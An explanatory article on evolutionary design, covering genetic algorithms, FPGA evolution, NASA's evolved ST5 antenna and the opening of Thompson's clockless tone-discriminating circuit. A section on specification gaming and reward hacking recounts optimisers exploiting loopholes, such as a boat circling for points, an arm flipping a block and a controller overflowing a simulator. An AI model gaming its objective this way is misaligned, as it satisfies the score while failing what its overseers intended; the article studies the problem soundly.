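# Evolved antennas and circuits: when using overlooked physics is an invention and when it is an exploit

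## What is evolutionary design, and what physics do designers leave out?

In evolutionary design, an engineer states what a device should do, and a computer program repeatedly generates candidates, scores them and uses the better ones to make more. Some of the results look like nothing an engineer would draw, and writers often cite three of them together. NASA launched the three satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission with evolved antennas on 22 March 2006, according to the NASA document *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, and engineers accept the antenna as a success. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit that tells two tones apart using electrical effects that chip designers normally ignore. Paul Layzell tried to evolve oscillators, but some of his circuits scored well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, as Bird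 and Layzell reported in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). People still disagree about whether the two circuits are inventions or a sort of cheating, even though the same kind of search produced all three devices.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good designs by keeping a population of candidates, scoring them, and copying, mixing and randomly altering the better ones to make new candidates. Each design must be in a form the program can cut up and change, such as a string of bits. For a circuit, each bit might set one switch on a chip. The *fitness function* is the formula that turns a candidate's measured behaviour into the score used for selection. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance it covers before it falls, an example from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018),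 a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field.

A toy problem shows the whole cycle. Theorists who analyse these algorithms, as in *Standard Steady State Genetic Algorithms Can Hillclimb Faster than Mutation-only Evolutionary Algorithms* (2017), often use a fitness function called OneMax, which counts the 1s in a string. Take strings of six bits, so that the highest possible score is 6, and start with four random strings: 110100 (score 3), 001011 (score 3), 100000 (score 1) and 011110 (score 4). One round of the search, called a generation, then has four steps:

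1. *Elitism.* The program copies the best string, 011110, into the next generation unchanged, so that the best score cannot fall.
2. *Selection.* The program draws parents at random, with odds that favour high scores. In the "roulette-wheel" version, which *Evolutionary Dynamics in a Simple Model of Self-Assembly* (2011) sets out, the chance of drawing string *i* is its score divided by the sum of all the scores, P(i) = f_i / Σ_j f_j. The scores here add up to 11, so 011110 has a chance of 4/11 (about 36%) at each draw and 100000 has 1/11 (about 9%).
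3. *Crossover.* The program cuts two parents at the same point and joins the front of one to the back of the other.
4. *Mutation.* The program flips each bit with some small probability.

Suppose the draws fall like this:

| New string | Where it comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 011110 | the old best string, unchanged | 4 |
| 111110 | first two bits of 110100, last four of 011110 | 5 |
| 111011 | first three bits of 011110, last three of 001011, then a mutation in the first bit | 5 |
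| 001000 | first four bits of 001011, last two of 110100 | 1 |

The average score has risen from 2.75 to 3.75. One child scored lower than both its parents and will probably leave no offspring. If the program now crosses 111110 with 111011 after the fifth bit, it gets 111111 and the search is over. The program needs only the scores, with no information about what a 1 is for or why one string beat another.

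OneMax is easy because every additional 1 raises the score. In real tasks, the first candidates often all score the same, so selection has no basis for favouring any of them. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved circuits on a modern chip and found that a random circuit very probably scores zero, often because nothing connects to its output. They therefore tried random circuits, usually a few dozen, until one scored above zero, and seeded the first population with it.

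The other remedy is a *shaping term*, a part of the fitness function that rewards partial progress so that the search can get started. Layzell needed one because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. He rewarded the strength of the output signal even where the signal was only noise. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing game in which a program that learned by trial and reward received extra points for hitting green blocks along the course. The best strategy was then to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The paper notes that shaping can change the best strategy unless it is "potential-based", which means roughly that the program is rewarded only for the change in some fixed measure of progress, so it gains nothing by going round in a loop.

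### Testing in hardware or in simulation

In *intrinsic evolution*, the experimenter builds and measures every candidate in real hardware. In *extrinsic evolution*, a simulation scores the candidates, and the experimenter builds only the chosen ones. NASA's antenna came from extrinsic evolution, and both disputed circuits from intrinsic evolution.

Most researchers test candidate designs in simulation. In robotics, Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007) explain in *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* that a search may need a great many trials, real robots run only in real time, and a bad early controller can damage the robot or hurt a bystander. Circuits are quicker to test, but Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load each candidate onto their chip, so a run of 50 candidates over 100 generations spends nearly five hours on loading. They say simulation also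 dominates because manufacturers want designs that do not depend on one particular device.

Intrinsic evolution of circuits became practical with the *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and wiring are set by loading configuration bits. The bits are stored in memory on the chip and determine what each cell computes and which of its neighbours feed it, so loading new bits turns the same chip into a different circuit. An evolutionary algorithm treats this string of bits like 011110 in the toy example. On the chip that Whitley and colleagues used, one block of cells takes 864 bits, and they worked with 96 blocks, or nearly 83,000 bits. That was far too many to search, so they allowed only some of the bits to vary. Thompson could load random strings without checking them first, because no configuration could damage his chip. Its internal connections all ran one way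 and could never join two outputs together.

### The rules behind a logic gate

An FPGA is a digital chip, and digital logic is a *design abstraction*, a simplified model that lets designers ignore most of the physics of the parts. In this model, a logic gate takes in 0s and 1s and outputs a 0 or a 1. Physically, the gate is a small group of transistors with high gain, meaning that a small change in the input voltage causes a large change in the output voltage. For most inputs, the output quickly settles near the supply voltage, which designers read as 1, or near zero, which they read as 0. Switching between them takes a few nanoseconds, during which the output passes through all the voltages in between.

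Digital designers can ignore the voltage's trip between 0 and 1 because they follow rules, the most important of which concerns feedback. A NOT gate outputs the opposite of its input, so if its output is wired back to its input, neither 0 nor 1 is consistent. In a real gate, the voltage may swing up and down at a rate that depends on the gate's delay, or it may settle somewhere in the middle. Memory depends on feedback, so designers let a signal return only at set instants, usually the ticks of a clock that the whole chip shares. This gives every gate time to reach an extreme before its inputs change again. With no uncontrolled loops and a slow enough clock, the model of 0s and 1s is accurate.

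A test by Whitley and colleagues shows some of what the model leaves out. They configured a chain of logic cells by hand to oscillate without a clock, then loaded the identical configuration onto four FPGAs of the same model in the same room conditions. The four chips ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6%. The four circuits are identical as digital logic, but their frequency depends on how fast each physical cell responds, which varies from chip to chip. Four chips is a small sample, and Whitley and colleagues call the test coarse, but the result is what one would expect from ordinary manufacturing variation.

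In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson argues that human designers have no choice but to accept these restrictions. To design a circuit on paper with all of its physics in play, a person would need the coupled differential equations for the electronic and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon at every stage of the work. Nobody can do that, so designers break the system into parts small enough to understand, restrict how the parts can affect each other, then treat each finished part as a unit and repeat the procedure at a higher level. Gates become adders, adders become processors, and at each level the designer can ignore the details of the level below. The clock and the ban on stray loops are restrictions on how the parts can affect each other.

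An algorithm that tests candidates on a real chip does not need these restrictions, because it measures the circuit's overall behaviour instead of predicting it from the parts. Thompson concludes that the restrictions can be dropped, and that a search without them can use the silicon more efficiently. His argument is sound with regard to the difficulty of design, but design abstractions also make a design portable. A clocked digital configuration works on every sound chip of its type because it does not use the properties that differ between chips. The buyer of an evolved circuit may still want that portability.

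### Where overlooked physics can lie

*Unmodelled physics* means the physical effects that a designer's abstraction or simulation leaves out. Some of these effects occur inside the device, such as a chip's delays, its small stray capacitances and the continuous swing of voltage in a gate. Thompson's tone circuit uses effects of this kind.

Unmodelled physics can also lie outside the device, in the room or in the measuring equipment. The radio signals that Layzell's circuits amplified came from the surroundings. In earlier experiments, he had found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was observing them with. An oscilloscope's electrical resistance is so high, about 10 million ohms, that engineers can usually ignore its effect on a circuit, but these circuits were using it as a path to zero volts. Layzell confirmed this by simulating one of them with a resistor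 in place of the oscilloscope, and it worked.

Extrinsic evolution has a different problem, because a simulator can contain effects that do not exist in nature at all. Lehman and colleagues collected several cases:

- Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulated world whose method of calculating motion built up errors when parts moved fast. Creatures that twitched small parts of their bodies very quickly gained energy from nowhere and shot through the water.
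- William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got one with all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, the next run broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.
- Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect scores turned up almost at once, from controllers that applied a force so enormous that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator took this for a very gentle landing.

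Even deliberate additions to a simulator can have this effect. Experimenters often add random noise to simulated sensors so that the evolved controllers will cope with real ones. Sofge and colleagues cite a study by Nick Jakobi and others in which too much noise did harm, because controllers could evolve to rely on it.

The choice between hardware and simulation therefore determines which overlooked physics a search can use. A candidate on a real chip can't exploit simulator errors, but it can use anything in the chip or the laboratory. A simulated candidate can use only what the programmer put in, including the mistakes. Bird and Layzell make this point about sensors, arguing that an experimenter simulates only the parts of the environment that seem relevant, so a simulated circuit could not have become a radio unless somebody had already put radio waves into the model.

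*Substrate exploitation* here means reaching a high score by relying on unmodelled physics of the device or its surroundings. The substrate is the physical material or device in which a design is realised, such as one particular chip. The term is neutral, and it excludes simulator errors. A controller that depends on a number overflowing in the simulator can't use that effect once somebody builds it, so nobody defends such results as designs, though they are useful for finding bugs.

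### Specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a stated objective without achieving what the objective's author wanted. In one example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down.

The same search can give a welcome or an unwelcome result, because the author's intention affects the algorithm only through the score. Lehman and colleagues describe an example of each. Sims scored simulated land creatures on their average speed over ten seconds, and unexpectedly got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. He wanted creatures that propel themselves, so he counted this as a failure and changed the test to remove the advantage of initial height. Antoine Cully and others looked for the fastest gait of a six-legged robot for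 every possible pattern of foot contact, including the one in which no foot ever touches the ground, which they thought impossible. For that pattern, the search returned a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. They were delighted, because they wanted a stock of ways for a damaged robot to keep moving, and walking on the elbows is one.

Krakovna and colleagues place such results on a spectrum, where an unexpected solution is a welcome novelty if the specification is right and gaming if it is wrong. They say they have no objective way to tell the two apart. They also expect the problem to get worse as algorithms improve, since a stronger algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification that a weaker one would miss. Lehman and colleagues add that a loophole is often easier to reach than the intended result; for example, falling over takes much less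 coordination than walking.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the closely related term "reward hacking". It compares a proxy, the reward the designer wrote down, with the true reward, the one the designer cares about. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward, and a proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Applying this definition to evolved hardware requires knowing the true reward, which the hardware experiments did not always state. Thompson's fitness function, for example, measured how differently a circuit responded to two tones on one chip and did not include performance on any other chip.

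## How was NASA's antenna evolved, and why was it accepted?

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing about 25 kg, that would measure the Earth's magnetic field and send the data to the ground. NASA wrote down the requirements for their antennas before any search for a design began, and hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University to design them by conventional means. At the same time, a group led by Jason Lohn at NASA's Ames Research Center used evolutionary algorithms to try to meet the same requirements.

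### What the antenna had to do

The *gain* of an antenna in some direction is how much power it sends that way compared with an imaginary antenna that spreads the same power evenly in all directions. Engineers give the ratio in decibels. The two antennas are equal at 0 decibels, and the real one sends about twice as much at 3 and about a third as much at −5. An antenna cannot add power, so if it sends more in one direction it must send less in others. A *null* is a direction in which the antenna sends almost nothing.

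A radio wave's electric field is at right angles to its direction of travel. In a wave with *circular polarisation*, the field rotates as the wave moves forward, like the thread of a screw, instead of staying in one plane. A ground station set up for such waves receives the same signal no matter how far the satellite has rotated about the line between them. This is useful for ST5, whose satellites spin about 40 times a minute. Gain is measured here in dBic, where "i" stands for isotropic, meaning a radiator that is equally strong in all directions, and "c" stands for circular.

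The *voltage standing wave ratio* (VSWR) measures how well power passes from a cable into an antenna. If the two are badly matched, part of the wave reflects back towards the transmitter. The outgoing and returning waves reinforce each other at some points along the cable and weaken each other at others, and the VSWR is the highest voltage divided by the lowest. A VSWR of 1 means that no power returns. At 1.2, slightly less than 1% returns, and at 1.5, 4% does.

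Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, give the main requirements:

- a gain of at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the zenith, all the way round;
- a VSWR under 1.2 at the transmitting frequency, 8470 MHz, and under 1.5 at the receiving frequency, 7209.125 MHz;
- a mass under 165 g, and a size that fits into a cylinder 15.24 cm (six inches) high and wide.

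"Zenith" here means straight out from the deck the antenna stands on, so 90 degrees from zenith is level with the deck. The antenna was difficult to design because it had to combine a wide beam of circularly polarised waves with a wide range of frequencies.

NASA also issued a "desired" specification of 2 dBic at 80 degrees and 4 dBic at 90, because of how the satellites would face the Earth. The contractor aimed for this specification with a quadrifilar helix, an antenna made of four wires wound in a spiral round a common axis. The helix did not strictly meet the required pattern, but the mission's managers were willing to accept it. Lohn's group aimed for the required pattern and ignored the desired one.

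### Building an arm from instructions

The group decided in advance, based on earlier work with wire antennas, that the antenna would have one short feed wire and four identical arms of bent wire, each turned 90 degrees from the next. The algorithm therefore had to design only one arm, which the program copied to make the other three.

The group ran two algorithms that described an arm differently. One used a list of coordinates, so an arm of four straight pieces took 12 numbers. The other used a tree of two kinds of building instructions, similar to those in the children's programming language LOGO, where commands steer a "turtle" that draws lines. *Forward* adds a wire of a given length and radius in the current direction and moves to its end. *Rotate* only changes the current direction, by a given angle about the x, y or z axis.

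The program starts building at the top of the feed wire, 0.4 cm above the deck, with the direction set to straight up. If the first instruction is rotate-y(1.047), the direction tips 1.047 radians, or 60 degrees, away from vertical. If forward(1.0, 0.032) comes next, the program adds a wire 1 cm long and 0.032 cm in radius, which ends 0.87 cm out from the axis and 0.9 cm above the deck. The next instruction continues from there. Where the tree splits, both branches continue from the same point, so the arm forks. Once the arm is complete, the program adds three copies, turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

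The best antenna from the tree algorithm, ST5-3-10, had a needlessly long description. Two rotations are enough to point a wire in any direction, but its tree contained up to a dozen in a row. The group selected antennas for their performance, so there was no pressure to keep the description short.

The tree algorithm used a population of 200, and the coordinate algorithm used a population of 50. The group stopped a run after 100 generations, or earlier if the best score had not improved for 40 generations or the average score had not improved for 10. According to a NASA press release carried by SpaceNews, the initial design took about ten hours on 120 personal computers.

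### Scoring a candidate

A simulator called NEC4 (Numerical Electromagnetics Code, Version 4) scored every candidate. Programs of this type divide the wires into short pieces, work out the current in each piece, including the effect of all the others, and calculate the radiated waves from the currents. The tree algorithm then combined the results into one number, which it tried to make as small as possible:

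F = VSWR term × gain-error term × gain-outlier term

The VSWR term is the product of two figures, one for the transmitting frequency and one for the receiving frequency. At the transmitting frequency, the program penalizes any VSWR above 1.15 by adding twice the excess, so 1.30 becomes 1.30 + 2 × (1.30 − 1.15) = 1.60. It leaves values between 1.1 and 1.15 unchanged and counts anything below 1.1 as 1.1, so reducing the VSWR further has no benefit. The same rule applies at the receiving frequency, with a threshold of 1.25 instead of 1.15.

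To compute the gain-error term, the program takes the gain every 5 degrees from 40 to 90 degrees and all the way round, which makes about 800 directions. The term is 1 plus a tenth of the sum of the shortfalls below 0.5 dBic. It works as a shaping term, because a bad antenna scores better even if it improves only slightly in a few directions. The gain-outlier term is 1 plus 0.1 for every direction in which the gain is under 0.01 dBic, so that the gain there misses the requirement or only just meets it.

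For example, a candidate with a VSWR of 1.30 for transmitting and 1.20 for receiving has a VSWR term of 1.60 × 1.20 = 1.92. If its gain is −0.5 dBic in ten directions, the ten shortfalls of 1.0 add up to 10, so the gain-error term is 2, and the ten failures make the outlier term 2 as well. F is then 1.92 × 2 × 2 = 7.68. The lowest possible score is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.21. Because the terms multiply, a candidate cannot make up for a bad pattern with an excellent VSWR.

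The gain requirement was 0 dBic, but Lohn and colleagues set the target at 0.5 dBic to allow for errors in the simulation. To allow for manufacturing errors, the program scored each antenna several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst score. A design that worked only if its wires bent at exactly the right angle would therefore score badly. Lohn and colleagues also found that antennas evolved with this noise tended to perform well over a wider range of frequencies.

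Nearby metal changes how an antenna behaves, so the simulation had to include the satellite in some form. The satellite is 13 to 15 wavelengths across, and simulating all of it for every candidate would have taken too long. The group replaced it with an infinite flat sheet of metal. They later analysed the good designs on a finite sheet with the size and shape of the top of the satellite.

### The new orbit and the single arm

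ST5-3-10 was already going through flight-qualification tests when NASA changed the launch vehicle, and the orbit changed with it. The planned orbit was a long ellipse reaching about 35,000 km above the Earth. The satellites instead flew in a polar orbit between about 300 and 4,500 km, according to *Space Technology 5*, Carlisle and Webb's mission report from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The ground station could now be almost anywhere in the satellite's sky. A later paper by Linden, Hornby and colleagues reports that NASA therefore added a requirement for a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0 and 40 degrees from the zenith.

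This figure is lenient, but no antenna with four identical arms can meet it, because such an antenna has a null at the zenith. Each piece of wire in an arm has a partner in the opposite arm, where the sideways part of the current flows the opposite way, so their contributions cancel directly overhead. The upright part of the current radiates nothing toward the zenith, because a current does not radiate along its own direction. The null therefore remains however the search bends the arm.

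The group therefore changed the antenna to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, because they had found forked arms hard to make precisely enough. A single arm is not guaranteed to send equally well on all sides, and on a spinning satellite an uneven pattern makes the signal rise and fall with every turn. So they replaced the outlier term in the fitness function with a smoothness term, which measures how much the gain varies around each circle of directions at the same angle from the zenith. It uses the standard deviation of the gain and gives some angles more weight than others.

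The new rule for gain gave each angle its own target, its own outlier level and its own weight. From 0 to 80 degrees, the target was 2.0 dBic and the outlier level 0.0. At 85 and 90 degrees, the figures were −3.0 and −5.0. The penalty is zero if the gain reaches the target. Between the outlier level and the target, the penalty is the shortfall. Below the outlier level, it is the full distance from target to outlier level plus three times the remaining shortfall. The program multiplies the result by the weight, which at 60 degrees in the transmitting band is 3.0:

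| Gain at 60 degrees | Penalty before weighting | Penalty after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 dBic | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 dBic | 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 | 2.4 |
| −0.5 dBic | (2.0 − 0.0) + 3 × (0.0 + 0.5) = 3.5 | 10.5 |

At 20 degrees, the weight in this band was only 0.4, so a gain of −0.5 dBic added a penalty of 1.4 instead of 10.5. The target near the zenith was far above the −5 dBic that NASA required, but missing it added little to the penalty. The heaviest weight, 4.0, was at 70 degrees, in the middle of the range where NASA wanted a strong signal.

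In under a month, the group changed the software, evolved new designs and built prototypes. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, NASA approved one of the two new prototypes, ST5-33-142-7, for flight. It was a single piece of wire with several sharp bends.

### What the measurements say

The group had its prototypes tested at Goddard in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves so that reflections don't disturb the measurement. Lohn and colleagues say these tests confirmed that ST5-3-10 fully complied with the requirements, which is a bit generous for the VSWR. The measured values were slightly above the limits. The group attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would be within the limits once the mismatch was corrected. Linden and colleagues say the chamber tests confirmed that ST5-33-142-7, the antenna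 that flew, met the revised requirements.

They also compared the evolved antennas with the contractor's helix on a mock-up of the satellite. Each satellite has one antenna on its top deck and one on its bottom deck, and the transmitter feeds both, so the performance of the pair is what matters. Efficiency here is the share of the power supplied that the antennas send out:

| Antennas on the mock-up | Efficiency |
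|---|---|
| two conventional antennas | 38% |
| one conventional, one evolved | 80% |
| two evolved antennas | 93% |

The group reported that the first evolved antenna took about three person-months of labour up to the first prototype, compared with five for the helix. Unlike the helix, the evolved antenna needed no phasing circuit, so it had fewer parts to build that could fail.

These are all the team's own figures, and they compare evolution with one design from one contractor. The helix's beam shape was meant for the original orbit and the "desired" specification, so it wasn't a competitor for the new requirements. The published plot of patterns on the mock-up labels the evolved antenna ST5-104-33, which is not the one that flew (it may be the other of the two new prototypes). The three person-months probably leave out most of the work on the software, which took two years according to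 the NASA release. Lohn and colleagues also say that they did not try to compare their algorithms with each other or with other search methods, and did no statistics over repeated runs. Their results are good evidence that the evolved antennas worked well, but don't show whether evolution was the best way to find them or how a second contractor would have done given the new requirements.

The group's comparison of its antennas with the contractor's became more favourable over time. *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, written before the flight, calls the first two evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's, as does *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008). *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) reports that the same two antennas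 "outperformed" it. The earlier wording seems safer for ST5-3-10, since the group and the contractor were aiming at different specifications.

Each ST5 satellite carried one evolved antenna and one conventional antenna, though people often speak as if the evolved one had replaced the other. Carlisle and Webb report that the evolved antenna faced north and the conventional one, a quadrifilar helix with the beam developed for the orbit NASA had given up, faced south. This pairing had reached 80% on the mock-up. The satellites operated for their planned 90 days in 2006, and Carlisle and Webb write that the evolved antennas "performed very well" and were in use throughout. They list better coverage, significantly higher efficiency and easier construction among the advantages over the helix, but they give the greatest weight to the quick and cheap redesign after the change of orbit.

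NASA had another reason to accept the antenna. ST5 belonged to a programme for testing new technology in space, so flying an evolved antenna was one of the mission's purposes, as Lohn and colleagues pointed out in 2003. A commercial satellite operator might have asked for more evidence.

### Known physics in an unusual shape

The ST5 antenna looks like a bent paper clip, and its designers say that an expert would be unlikely to produce such a shape. The physics behind it is ordinary. NEC4 calculates currents in wires and the waves they send out, and antenna engineers had been using programs of this family for decades. The search that produced ST5-33-142-7 could use only effects that were already in the model. An engineer can put the finished antenna into the same simulator and see why it works. Its shape is new, and the search found it among an enormous number of possible shapes that nobody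 had tried.

The search could use unmodelled physics in Thompson's and Layzell's experiments, but for the antenna such physics was only a risk. The simulation left out the satellite's real edges and the small errors made in bending the wire by hand, so the search could not use them, but they could make the finished antenna perform worse than predicted. The headroom, the random changes to the joints and the second analysis on a sheet of the right size were there to guard against this. If the search had exploited an error in NEC4, measurements in the test chamber would have revealed it.

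The chamber measurement was independent of the simulator, which is what matters here, but not fully independent of the people involved, since two of the people who wrote the 2003 paper worked in Goddard's Microwave Systems Branch. The mission then tested the antenna in space, where it was meant to work, with real data to send, and nobody could have arranged that test to suit the antenna. The group knew the conditions of use beforehand, and when those conditions changed, it changed the fitness function to match.

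In this case, the evolutionary algorithm needed more from people than a specification. They chose a single arm after seeing that four arms could not work, removed the branches because they were hard to fabricate, and set all the targets and weights. If they had kept four arms and changed only the fitness function, the search would have kept failing at the zenith however long it ran.

### A second antenna, for a relay satellite

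The same group later evolved an antenna for TDRS-C, one of NASA's Tracking and Data Relay Satellites, which relay signals between other spacecraft and the ground. The group had to design the element for an array of 46 identical elements on the satellite. Each element needed a gain above 15 dBic straight ahead and above 10 dBic up to 20 degrees to either side, in both senses of circular polarisation. The original specification called for two types of element, one that only received and one that both transmitted and received.

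This time the group chose a crossed-element Yagi, which resembles an old rooftop television antenna with a row of crosses instead of single rods. The algorithm worked on a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the program converted into dimensions within ranges the engineers thought reasonable. The first number set the height, between 3 and 4 wavelengths at the lowest frequency (roughly 44 to 59 cm), so a value of 0.5 would give 3.5 wavelengths. Each remaining pair of numbers set the spacing and size of one cross. This representation cannot produce anything as strange as the ST5 wire, but nearly every candidate is at least a plausible antenna.

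The group combined the evolutionary algorithm with a stochastic hill-climber, a simpler search that makes random changes to a design and keeps the ones that help. This produced a single element that met both specifications, which reduces testing and assembly. They built it, and Linden and colleagues report that the laboratory results agreed well with the simulation.

One more antenna makes it slightly less likely that the ST5 simulation was right by luck. Linden and colleagues recommend evolutionary design for spacecraft parts wherever simulators are fast, accurate and capable enough. Antennas made from a few pieces of metal meet that condition unusually well.

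### The award for "human-competitive" results

In 2004, before the launch, the group entered its first antennas for the Humies, a new annual prize for results produced by evolutionary methods and comparable to human work. The organisers' *Definition of "Human-Competitive"* lists eight criteria, and an automatically created result must satisfy at least one of them to count. Criterion A, for example, is that the result would qualify as a patentable invention today or improves on a patented one.

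Lohn, Hornby and Linden claimed three of the eight in their entry:

- *D*, that the result is publishable as a new scientific result in its own right, whether or not a machine created it. They pointed to a workshop on genetic programming and an engineering symposium on antennas.
- *E*, that it equals or beats the most recent human solution to a long-standing problem, one with a series of steadily better human solutions.
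- *G*, which concerns the difficulty of the problem.

They gave the same reason for E and G. The contractor had won the job against several other organisations, but its antenna did not meet the mission's requirements, and the evolved antenna did.

The judges awarded the entry a gold prize of $1,500, and gave another to Lee Spector of Hampshire College for evolved programs for quantum computers. They judged six of the eleven entries to be human-competitive. The claim for criterion E looks like the weakest part of the case, because building an antenna for one satellite is hardly a long-standing problem with a series of improving solutions. The statement about the contractor also leaves out that the mission's managers had been willing to accept the helix. An entry needs to meet only one criterion, and D is easier to defend, at least on the strength of the antenna symposium, where people had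 no special reason to care about evolution.

All the criteria apply to the result and how it compares with human work, and none of those the group relied on concerns the physics behind it. This makes no difference for the antenna. But an evolved circuit that works on only one chip could also be publishable as a new scientific result, so the award's definition would not settle whether the circuit is an invention for an engineer who has to build a thousand of them.

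### Machine-designed antennas and radio parts in 2026

Researchers now often call this "inverse design", since the designer states the behaviour and a program finds the shape. Many of them divide the metal into small squares, or pixels, and let the program decide which to keep. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) describes radio chip layouts made this way, in which some tiles touch only at their corners and others are not connected to the rest. The study tests whether a language model can work out an equivalent circuit from such a layout. *A Survey on the Symbiosis of Artificial Intelligence and Terahertz Networks* (2026) covers programs that choose the architecture, layout and component values of power amplifiers for 30 to 120 GHz.

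Neural networks now do much of the scoring. Full electromagnetic simulation is slow, so researchers train a network on many simulated examples and use it to predict results for new shapes. They then have to check the network against the simulator, as well as the simulator against the hardware.

Some antenna designs have been shown to work only in simulation. *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) presents four antennas for bands between 22 and 30 GHz, and counts a design as successful if, in a full simulation, the antenna reflects less than a tenth of the power in its band. All four succeeded, and the neural network had predicted the frequency of three of them to within 0.2 GHz. The criterion corresponds to a VSWR of about 1.9, which is much looser than ST5's requirement. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026),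 which designs circuit boards in a similar way, warns that its method is still subject to simulation error and that designs need physical validation before anyone relies on them.

Others have built what their programs proposed. In *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion*, Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues (2026) used a generative model, of the type used in image generators, to design radio filters on boards 8 mm square. They fabricated two. One replaces a conventional filter whose gaps were too narrow for the manufacturing rules, and the program designed the other from only a description of the desired response. The average error they highlight, 0.77 decibels, compares the target response with their own network's prediction, not with measurements of the hardware.

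The work closest to the ST5 project is *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer*, by Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026). Each antenna is a 10-by-10 grid of pixels, which allows about 10^30 layouts. They simulated 500,000 random layouts, about 10,000 a day, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to generate a layout pixel by pixel for a requested response. A second network predicts how each proposed layout will behave, and the program keeps the best. Different layouts can behave almost identically at the antenna's input, so the method offers several designs for the same request, and an engineer can choose the one with better gain or more tolerance for manufacturing errors. Yun and colleagues fabricated and measured some of these antennas, and they report that visibly different layouts gave the requested response.

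## How did an evolved circuit tell two tones apart without a clock?

Adrian Thompson scored every candidate on a real chip, so his search, unlike NASA's, was not limited to the physics in a simulator. In 1996 he obtained a circuit that tells two tones apart with very few parts. Its timing depends on a property of the silicon that he and Paul Layzell still could not identify three years later. Thompson chose the task as a first step towards pattern recognition and signal processing rather than to make a product, although he suggested that a similar circuit might decode binary data sent over a telephone line as two tones.

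### A slow task for fast parts

The chip was an XC6216, an FPGA made by Xilinx, with a grid of 64 by 64 logic cells. Thompson used only a corner of 10 by 10 cells, with one input and one output in fixed positions. Each cell connects to its four neighbours and contains a function unit. The unit can compute any logical function of two inputs, or act as a *multiplexer*, a switch that passes on one of two inputs depending on a third. On each of its four sides, the cell sends out either the function unit's result or a signal arriving from one of the other sides. A cell can therefore serve as a wire between two neighbours while its function unit does something else.

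The input was a 1 kHz or 10 kHz *square wave*, a voltage that jumps between low and high and spends equal time at each. (The actual frequencies were 1.042 and 10.416 kHz, which were easier to generate.) The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts during one tone and at 0 volts during the other.

Telling the two tones apart is easy with a clock. A 1 MHz clock ticks 500 times while a 1 kHz wave is high and 50 times while a 10 kHz wave is high, so a simple counter can distinguish them. A resistor and a capacitor with a time constant of 100 microseconds would also work, because the capacitor charges to 39% of the full voltage in 50 microseconds and to 99% in 500. Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any components outside the chip.

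The cells are far too fast to measure such times directly. A change at a cell's input reaches its output in less than 5 nanoseconds. The high part of the 10 kHz wave lasts 50 microseconds, which is at least 10,000 cell delays, and the high part of the 1 kHz wave lasts at least 100,000. A signal that passed through all 100 cells in a row would arrive after at most 500 nanoseconds, a hundredth of the shorter time. A chain through all 4,096 cells of the chip would delay it by at most about 20 microseconds.

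Feedback could in principle solve this problem, because a loop of fast parts can oscillate or hold a state for much longer than any one part takes to respond. But the search would have to find a network of loops whose joint behaviour depends on tones that change thousands of times more slowly than the cells respond. According to Thompson, many people thought this was impossible.

### The search

Thompson encoded the corner of the chip as a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell. Eight of a cell's bits set what it sends out on its four sides, and the other ten configure its function unit. There are 2^1800 possible strings, about 10^542, and the run tested no more than 250,000 of them.

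The algorithm was conventional, like the OneMax example. It began with 50 random strings, and each new generation consisted of the best string, unchanged, plus 49 offspring. Thompson replaced the roulette wheel with selection by rank, in which the best string has twice as many expected offspring as the middle one. Selection by rank depends only on the order of the scores, so it still works when they are all close to zero, as they were at first. The program crossed two parents with a probability of 0.7. It then flipped each bit with a probability of 0.0015, which averages 2.7 mutations per string and leaves about one string in 15 unmutated.

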